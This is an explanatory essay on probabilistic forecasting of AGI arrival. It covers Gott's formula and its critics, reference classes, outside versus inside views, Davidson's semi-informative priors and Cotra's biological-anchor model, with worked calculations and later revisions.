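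Caves argues that the only correct way to use something's present age is to start with a prior over its total lifespan, rule out every lifespan shorter than that age, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The relative probabilities of the remaining lifespans still come entirely from the prior. Gott's figures follow only if the prior density is proportional to one over the square of the total lifespan. That prior has no built-in time scale, so it has the same form whether lifespans are measured in minutes or centuries. It is absurd for human lifespans, because everyone knows roughly how long people live.

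In a sequel also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) recalls collecting the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students in 1999. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long, so by his own rule he should have expected to profit. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008.

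Gott had a better record. Of the 44 New York plays running when his 1993 paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% ranges he had given them. But Ord explains why this is weak support for the method. If someone guessed in every year of every person's life that the person's remaining years equalled their age, exactly half of the guesses would be too high and half too low. Yet the guesses would be terrible, giving babies a few months and 90-year-olds another 90 years. Gott's ranges can likewise be right as often as stated across many cases and still be badly wrong about a single case whose age is known, such as AGI.

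### The reply to Caves

Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), defend a more modest version of Gott's idea. They imagine a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two of them. A sign at one says it has been shooting for some minutes, and a sign at the other says years. They argue that the visitor should expect the second to go on for longer. Monton had changed his mind, since he and Roush had called Gott's argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001).

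As Monton and Kierland read him, Gott never meant the formula for cases where people have real information about lifespans, so the birthday party doesn't refute it. Caves also makes a mathematical objection, that a random observer is more likely to come across long-lived things, and that allowing for this exactly cancels the extra information Gott draws from the age. Monton and Kierland reply that a prior can describe the things that exist now, in which case it already includes that allowance. Even where Gott's exact numbers fail, a greater age can still be a sign of a longer future. A couple married for decades will probably stay married longer than a couple married for weeks, though nobody should use Gott's formula to estimate how much longer.

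The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Caves himself calls the formula the best bet when no time scale can be identified, so both sides would want to know what else people know about the process.

A baseball example from Caves is closer to the case of AGI because it also involves waiting for a success. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series. Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that all 30 clubs had an equal chance each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One win is weak evidence, but the second method is clearly better because it uses a fact about how the competition works. Comparable facts about AI, where known, should likewise override an estimate based only on the number of years without success.

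Gott's argument also requires the moment of observation to be random. He warned that a wedding guest shouldn't predict that a marriage will end soon because it is only a minute old, since guests come to see it begin. People may be asking about AGI in 2026 because AI has become so capable. If so, they are more likely than a random observer to be near the end of the wait, and 12.5% is too low. This effect is hard to measure because researchers have been asking about AGI since 1956.

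### Which past cases count?

Most people who want better information than a count of years look at how similar things have gone before. The set of past cases they use to get a base rate is a reference class, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. As the philosopher Alan Hájek states it, an event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. For example, a 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, runners and smokers, and each class has its own death rate.

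Hájek argues that the reference class problem arises for every interpretation of probability. He says the theories that seem to escape it don't make clear why anyone should be guided by probabilities. Part of his answer is to treat every probability as relative to a condition. A person who smokes and runs then has one chance of death given smoking and another given running, and neither is *the* chance. This removes the contradiction between the two numbers, but the person still doesn't know which one to use.

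A large dataset can sometimes help. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. These tools are therefore more useful to an insurer than to someone forecasting the arrival of superintelligence, which is an individual case.

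Choosing a starting date from the table poses the same difficulty on a small scale, because choosing 1956 over Aristotle means deciding which efforts resemble today's. The possible classes for superintelligence differ much more. It could be grouped with ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build, many of which they built. One participant in an online debate grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whose success rate he took to be zero. The economist Robin Hanson compares it with the earlier jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry.

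### The outside view and the inside view

The outside view originally meant ignoring the details of a project and looking at the statistics of similar ones, while the inside view starts from the details. The outside view works very well for tasks like Christmas shopping, where a person can look back on many previous Decembers that differ from this one no more than they differ from each other.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in October 2005 over whether an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases, could work for AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that no past situation was similar enough. He wrote that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that analogies don't qualify because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI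 would arrive, and no sound way to put a number on the date.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of the same exchange, Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't need to meet such a strict standard. For this situation, he proposed the class of cases in which someone predicted an event and said it was unlike anything else. The class is well chosen, because claiming to be an exception puts a forecast in it. But nobody seems to have counted how many of those predictions came true, so the class can't yet be used to estimate a probability.

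Hanson later warned that people always have reasons why the old rules don't apply to the current case, as they did during the dotcom boom. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* objects to using the phrase "outside view" to end an argument that the evidence hasn't settled. He also applied Hanson's method to Hanson's own views. Hanson expected AIs to trade peacefully with people but was less hopeful about aliens. Yudkowsky asked why, if contacts between societies have become more peaceful as technology has advanced, the trend shouldn't extend to very advanced, very peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky thinks people search selectively for a reference class that supports what they already think.

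The complaint is fair, and the table of starting dates shows how much room there is for such a search. But it also applies to inside views, since a forecaster can pick convenient details as easily as convenient precedents. A forecaster who uses a reference class can at least name it, so critics can propose another and see how much the answer changes. If the probability goes from near zero to near certainty, as it can here, no single class deserves much confidence.

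Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" has become part of the problem. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting whatever sounds weird. He found one well-known forecasting model described as both an outside view and an inside view. By his estimate, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research. He had also heard someone say that, because nobody has seen AGI take off, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many take-offs to count.

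Kokotajlo advises dropping both terms and naming the method. One reviewer found this too absolute and suggested that people ask each other what they mean. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but stood by his own advice. Another reader liked the essay but kept using both terms because they help to separate looking for patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. Whether or not one keeps the terms, it helps to describe the 12% from Laplace's rule exactly, as a prior that comes from a model of repeated trials and contains no data about any technology other than AI.

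## What does the most developed prior of this kind say, and how much evidence would overturn it?

Laplace's rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research because it did not account for anything people knew about ambitious projects. Tom Davidson tried to fix this in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He keeps the rule's model of repeated trials but bases the first year's chance on the history of other research. The resulting "semi-informative prior" gives AGI about an 8% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036.

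Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year they learn how much work and computing power is going into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They know nothing about chess programs or chatbots. Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, had said he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Davidson wanted a comparable number, so he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036.

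### Four inputs

The person in isolation has to choose four things:

- The start date is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The definition of a trial settles what counts as one attempt. The simplest choice is a calendar year of research.
- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower that chance.

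After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{1/f+n/v}$$

With *f* at 1/2 and *v* at 1, this is Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2).

Davidson chooses *v* by asking how far failure should move someone. Suppose a person gives AGI a 1 in 100 chance in the first year, and then 50 years pass without it. If *v* is 0.1, their estimate for the next year drops to 1 in 600, which is too far, because 50 failures are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. If *v* is 10, even 100 failures lower it only to 1 in 110, which is too little. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range the choice hardly affects his results. He mostly uses 1, which gives a simple formula for the chance of success within the next *m* trials:

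$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ trials})=\frac{m}{1/f-1+n+m}$$

Before any failures, this reaches 50% when *m* is 1/*f* − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a median wait of 299 years.

### How hard did AGI look before anyone tried?

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, but considers the argument from each fairly weak.

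| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
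| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Scientific fields have often achieved their central aims. Davidson lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously estimates that a field has only a 25% chance of achieving its central aim within 100 years, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year.

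Considering all the transformative technologies under development in 2020 helps guard against overconfidence about any one of them. If researchers were working on ten, and each had a high chance of success every year, the world should expect several to succeed every decade. Davidson expects less than half of one per decade, which limits the chance he can give to any of them.

People often object that AGI would change too much to be realistic. Davidson quantifies this objection using the class of transformative technologies. He assumes that two developments on this scale have happened so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI would be one such development, so it can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind.

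The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. These are the best data of the four, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

Davidson's range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure. He thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. He did not work out what these would give, but they would presumably lower the estimate.

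In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson also conceded that his range for *f* may be too low because he chose it knowing that AGI hadn't arrived. If so, he counted the past failures to build AGI twice, once in choosing *f* and again in the formula. He also thought researchers' optimism before the Dartmouth workshop was some reason for a higher figure, though one far below 50%.

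### The calendar calculation

By the end of 2020, there had been 64 years without AGI, and 16 more would follow by the end of 2036. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI in those 16 years is

$$\frac{16}{299+64+16}=\frac{16}{379}\approx 4.2\%$$

First-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100 give 1.5% and 8.9%. (Epoch AI's explainer reports Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is roughly his result for 2036. Starting from 4% would have given 15%.)

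At the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures and the same target date is ten years away, so the chance is 10/379, or about 2.6%. For the next year alone it is 1/370, or 0.27%.

Under this prior, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected to wait three centuries learns little from the first 70 years. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. Davidson concludes that people can't justify a very low probability by pointing to decades of failed research. To get much below 5% for AGI by 2036, they would have to believe that, before anyone had started, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

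The start date also matters much less than in Gott's formula, where the chance for the next ten years ranged from 0.4% to 42%. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 4.8% if the trials began in 2000, 4.2% if they began in 1956 and 2.3% if they began in 1650. If they began in 5000 BC, the chance is 0.2% when every ancient year counts in full, but about 3% with the lower weights Davidson gives those years.

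### Counting researchers and computing power

To allow for the growth of the field, Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in all AI research to date, measured in researcher-years, as one trial.

He uses percentages because the first thousand researcher-years probably achieved more than the latest thousand. Counting every researcher-year equally would also mean, oddly, that after a thousand years of failure in an exponentially growing field, the chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever.

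Davidson links the new trials to the old ones by assuming that the calendar version is right for a field growing at a typical rate. He sets that rate at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

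In typical years, the 64 failures become about 159, and the 16 years to come become about 40. The chance by 2036 is then

$$\frac{40}{299+159+40}\approx 8\%$$

This nearly doubles the calendar result. Faster growth increases both the failures and the future attempts, but the extra failures make little difference to a denominator that already includes 299. Under Laplace's rule, that 299 would be 1, and the answer would stay at about 20%.

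Davidson also counts a trial each time the computing power used to train the largest AI system grows by 1%. This raises his central estimate to 15%. Computing power has been getting cheaper while developers spend more on it, so he expects many trials by 2036. He also gives half the weight to models in which the trials began only recently, when the largest systems had used as much computing power as a human brain might use in two weeks. These models include few failed trials, so past failures lower the estimate only slightly.

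### The combined estimate

Davidson gives each of the three kinds of trial a 30% weight and the remaining 10% to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He then updates the weights with Bayes' rule, so a model that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020 loses weight when AGI fails to arrive by then.

A simpler mixture shows how large this correction can be. Suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, the weights become about 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

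| Version | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, by 2036 | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's mixture, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Davidson's mixture, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The mixture's low figure combines several cautious choices and its high figure several bold ones, and Davidson regards both figures as quite extreme. The probability rises more slowly after 2036 because he assumes that spending on computing power stops growing then and the number of researchers grows at only 4.3% a year. According to Epoch AI, the central curve reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

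If a prior gives some weight to AGI being impossible, starting with a lower chance of success in 1956 can produce a higher forecast in 2020. Suppose someone gives impossibility a 20% weight and Laplace's rule the other 80%. Laplace's rule makes 64 straight failures so improbable that, after them, the weight on impossibility rises above 90% and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If the first-trial probability is lowered from 1/2 to 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

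### If AGI needs several breakthroughs

The basic model makes AGI more likely in the first year than in any later one, which is plainly wrong, so Davidson also tries a version in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. Each breakthrough has its own series of trials, and the chance of having them all by a given date is the product of the separate chances. The chance that AGI arrives in a particular year, if it hasn't arrived before, is then tiny at first, rises over several decades, and then slowly declines.

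Requiring more than one breakthrough slightly raises the estimate for 2036. If the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays at 25%, the estimate is 4.2% for one breakthrough, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. The extra requirements move probability from the early years, which have already passed, to later ones. The person in isolation also doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain, so there might be only one left.

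The chance is much lower if several breakthroughs are known to remain. Even with Laplace's generous 50% for each first trial, the chance by 2036 falls from 20% with one missing breakthrough to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. But this calculation treats the breakthroughs as unrelated. If researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 problems, that success would not raise the model's estimate for the last three. In practice, someone who had seen 997 solved would expect the others to be easier.

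### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

A reader of Epoch AI's explainer dismissed the whole approach as worthless. The reader argued that the earliest attempts at an invention have almost no chance and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites exist, so no constant chance of success could describe both periods. The reader also objected that "first trial" had no clear meaning. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament, with much the same chance each time. The critic answered that Edison's search came at the very end of a long history, and that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light.

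The critic is right about light bulbs, but the first-trial probability is a judgement about how long projects like this take and need not describe anything that happened in 1956. Someone who thinks AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the first century of research can use yearly trials with a first-trial probability of about 1/300, or monthly trials with one of about 1/3600. Both give a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

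The assumption of a constant chance is also less of a problem than it looks. Even if AGI becomes possible only at a sharp threshold, someone who has no idea when that will come must spread their probability over many dates. Davidson argues that any reasonable way of spreading it would change his result by less than a factor of two, provided the person holds the same views on how hard AGI looked at the start. He tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the original model's. He admits that he tried only a few such models and that his argument isn't conclusive.

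This defence works only for someone who can't tell how close the threshold is. The person in isolation can't, because Davidson withholds the evidence. He lists this omission as a weakness. In 2021, he thought it made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was visibly far from human performance at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. Ruling out AGI up to 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AI now does a good deal of scientific research, so the omission probably makes the estimate too low.

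Another worry is that the same method would give a sizeable chance to any wild prediction, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people who looked for it failed for centuries, and there is good reason to think it impossible. Most experts, by contrast, consider AGI possible in principle, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist.

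### How much evidence would overturn it?

By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio that raises a probability to 50% equals the odds against it. In Davidson's model with one virtual success, those odds are

$$\frac{1/f-1+n}{m}$$

With *f* at 1/300, this is (299 + 70)/10, or about 37, for AGI in the next ten years, and about 370 for AGI in the next year.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the next ten years | Likelihood ratio to reach 50% |
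|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 12 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 107 |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% | 307 |

Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years lowers the ratio from 37 to about 19, if the field has kept growing at 11% a year. Starting from Davidson's 4.6% gives about 21. These ratios are for AGI. Superintelligence should arrive no earlier, so forecasting it by the same date takes at least as much evidence.

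A ratio of 37 requires slightly more than five independent observations, each twice as likely if AGI is less than ten years away than if it isn't. A ratio of 370 requires eight or nine. Independent observations are hard to find, since five benchmark records from one larger training run are closer to a single observation. Someone who has already used the growth in computing power to raise their prior can't count that growth again as evidence.

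These numbers may be easier to judge by which dates the evidence has to rule out. If AGI doesn't arrive in the next ten years, the calendar model puts an 81% chance on it being more than a century away. Evidence that ruled out those distant dates, and did nothing else, would raise the chance of AGI in the next ten years to only 12%. To raise it to 50%, the evidence would have to rule out nearly every date more than 20 years away.

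Forecasters evidently disagree about how far the evidence should move someone from this prior. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Someone who started from the calendar prior would need a likelihood ratio of only about 7 to reach that figure. Reaching the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 would require a ratio between about 200 and 700, even if that milestone were no harder than AGI.

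Ratios that large can occur. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone, for which a prior of this kind would be useless once Apple announced the release date, because the announcement would be hundreds of times more likely if the phone was about to go on sale than if it wasn't. No comparable evidence has settled the date of AGI, and well-informed people's estimates still differ by decades.

While that lasts, the prior is most useful for working out what a forecast implies about the evidence. Someone who starts at 2.6% and now gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years should be able to name observations that, taken together, are 37 times as likely if AGI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. If they now give it 1% instead, they have to explain why the progress of AI since 1956 is almost three times as likely if AGI is more than ten years away as if it is closer.

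## What changes when the forecast is tied to computing power instead of years?

A count of failed years gives no idea how close any of the attempts came. Computing power might. If training a transformative AI system takes some number of arithmetic operations, and developers can afford more operations every year, then the date depends on when the second number overtakes the first. Davidson used computing power only to count failed trials. Other forecasters put the prior on the amount of computation required and let trends turn it into dates:

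$$P(\text{affordable by year } y)=P(R\le C_y\times E_y)$$

Here *R* is the number of operations that training would take with the methods of some base year, such as 2020. *C* is the number of operations the largest project could buy in year *y*, and *E* is how many times more efficient training methods have become since the base year. The product of *C* and *E* is called effective computing power.

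### Moravec's comparison with the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a simpler forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He then extrapolated the growth of computer speeds and expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010 and human-level AI to arrive between 2010 and 2020.

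In 2008, slightly ahead of forecast, supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had estimated was needed to run a brain, but human-level AI did not follow. A machine that fast is of little use without a program as good as the brain's. People need decades to learn what an adult knows, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an animal that could learn it.

### Cotra's six anchors

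In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model, which she defines as a single AI model whose many copies would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She also estimated when some project could afford to train one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises her draft report.

Since the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, she asks how much computation it took to "train" a brain. That question has several possible answers, which she calls biological anchors.

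| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
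| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor counts only the computation of one brain over 32 years. Cotra gives the lifetime anchor little weight because early versions of machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the anchor nearly implies that the largest systems of 2020 should already have been transformative.

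Cotra gives most of the weight in her forecast to the three neural network anchors. They start from the computation a brain performs per second and the number of adjustable parameters a network of that size would normally have. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra estimates how many from experiments on how performance improves with scale. She then multiplies by the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon is the time it takes to read the sentence, while for one that has to learn from the results of business plans, it could be months. The horizon is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty and ranges from one second to about 32 years.

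### From operations to a date

In Cotra's model, three trends determine how soon a project can meet these requirements. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run rises rapidly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

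Take the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ operations. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 by Cotra's original estimate, so it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion that year, which pays for 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, they are four times as efficient as in 2020, and effective computing power is 1.6 × 10²⁷. From then on, spending contributes 0.5 doublings a year, and prices and algorithms contribute 0.4 each. The wait from 2025 is

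$$\frac{\log_2\left(\dfrac{3\times10^{34}}{1.6\times10^{27}}\right)}{0.5+0.4+0.4}=\frac{24.2}{1.3}\approx 18.6\text{ years}$$

which gives a date of about 2044. The limit on spending would delay it by a year at most.

Adding up the weight on requirements below 3 × 10³⁴ gives a probability of roughly 45%. This includes most of the weight on the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors and half of the weight on the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's full calculation gives 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounds to 2050.

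These figures are far higher than Davidson's 20% by 2100 because computing power is assumed to grow exponentially. In the example, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by only about two and a half years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, which at that rate adds little more than three decades.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.

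Most of the change came from reconsidering what AI would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon be able to do the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, so she put more weight on short horizons. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, partly because large companies pay less than the list price.

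Cotra's new forecast gave a 50% chance by 2040 but only 60% by 2050. Some readers found the sudden slowdown strange, since it implied that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Cotra answered that the boom in spending couldn't last. Once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars, nobody can easily keep doubling the budget, so computing power grows more slowly and the yearly chance of success falls. A forecast based only on years of research has no such sudden slowdown. One reader accepted her explanation but pointed out that nobody knows when spending will slow, so the curve should bend more gradually.

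### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already criticized the report in 2021, in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". The essay began a long dispute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. Yudkowsky holds that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first is easy to graph, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. Moravec predicted the available computing power almost exactly, but his AGI forecast was still wrong.

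Yudkowsky also expects researchers to find a route to AGI that needs less computation than the one Cotra considered. The amount of computation biology uses would then be as irrelevant as the 20 watts of electricity the brain uses. Averaging several estimates based on biology and putting wide ranges around them doesn't help if none of them measures the right thing. Because knowledge accumulates, he thinks these estimates will mostly overstate the computation required.

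One of Yudkowsky's arguments could be checked against the past. If algorithms had become twice as efficient only every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have matched the best programs of 2021 when given about fifty times as much computing power. He doubted that anyone could have built a professional-level Go program that way.

He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had put it in 2050.

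In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky argues that Yudkowsky misread the purpose of Cotra's report, which Karnofsky takes to set a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. He reasons that by the time a project can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. Cotra herself writes that her model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or testing might cause delays, and underestimates it in the long term, when other routes may have opened.

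Karnofsky doesn't think past forecasts fit Platt's law closely. His own median was forty years away, while other people who used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. He also thinks that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much better than the usual assumption that no such AI was coming. The forecast would look even better if AI arrives sooner.

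Treating the forecast as an upper limit answers the objection that other routes might need less computing power, but it depends on the brute-force route working at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a scaled-up version of the GPT models of the time to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to those models had a good chance of working, given enough computation and decades of further invention.

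Reading the report as an upper limit also makes its median an odd central estimate. If routes that need less computing power are likely, the central estimate should be earlier than the median. Cotra considered this and used the median anyway, because she thought other distortions made her probabilities too high.

### What happened to the inputs

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares Cotra's inputs with later data. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's 2023 model, which added to Cotra's approach the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Cotra and Davidson came close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, but didn't allow for longer training runs. Their large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Altogether, effective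 computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. By the end of that period, matching the 2012 model took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress would be slower on something as broad as a transformative model, so she assumed a halving time of two to three years. With a 16-month halving time, the date in the worked example would have been about 2039 instead of 2044.

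Even that would have been too slow. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. By 2012 researchers had already found many of the easy improvements in image recognition, while AI still had plenty of room to improve on the hardest tasks. Cotra had adjusted for the difference between narrow and general tasks, but in the wrong direction.

More cautious inputs would have done worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about several of the same quantities. Rose Hadshar and the institute then put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. With those answers, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's inputs had given about 46% by 2050. By 2023 some of the superforecasters' answers were wrong, although they had made their forecasts two years after Cotra's report and for an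 earlier date than Cotra had.

Later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, so the researchers linked many tests and scored every model on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how this method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Researchers can then estimate how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older model's score.

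AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so estimates that depend on it are uncertain. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. He said that outsiders had typically guessed too high and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. This suggests that existing estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low, because a model that reached its score with less computation than outsiders assumed must have had better algorithms than they assumed.

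backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers all stages of training. According to a reply there, the word "most" means the largest Claude models may have used more.

All six of Cotra's medians are at least a hundred times higher than 10²⁶ operations, but they assume 2020 methods. If methods improve threefold a year for six years, 10²⁶ operations achieve as much as about 7 × 10²⁸ did in 2020. If they improve sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10³⁰. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor and below the short-horizon anchor. Since no AI has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra thought. The short-horizon anchor, which is 20 to 1,400 times higher than these figures, is still untested.

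Yudkowsky was right that Cotra had underestimated the growth of knowledge. That was the input to her forecast that failed, and his Go example had pointed to it. But GPT models did not stall where he expected. Alexander sees no change of paradigm since 2020, and counts newer models' ability to reason at length before answering as a modest break in the trend. Someone who gives more weight to that ability, and to the reinforcement learning that now follows initial training, could say that researchers did take a partly different route. Either way, progress came sooner than Cotra had forecast, which is consistent with Karnofsky's upper limit.

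### Did the wide prior protect against these errors?

The table repeats the worked example for each anchor's median, changing only the rate at which algorithms improve. It leaves out all of Cotra's limits.

| Anchor | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Before 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2029 | 2026 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2030 | 2027 |
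| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2036 | 2031 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2041 | 2035 |

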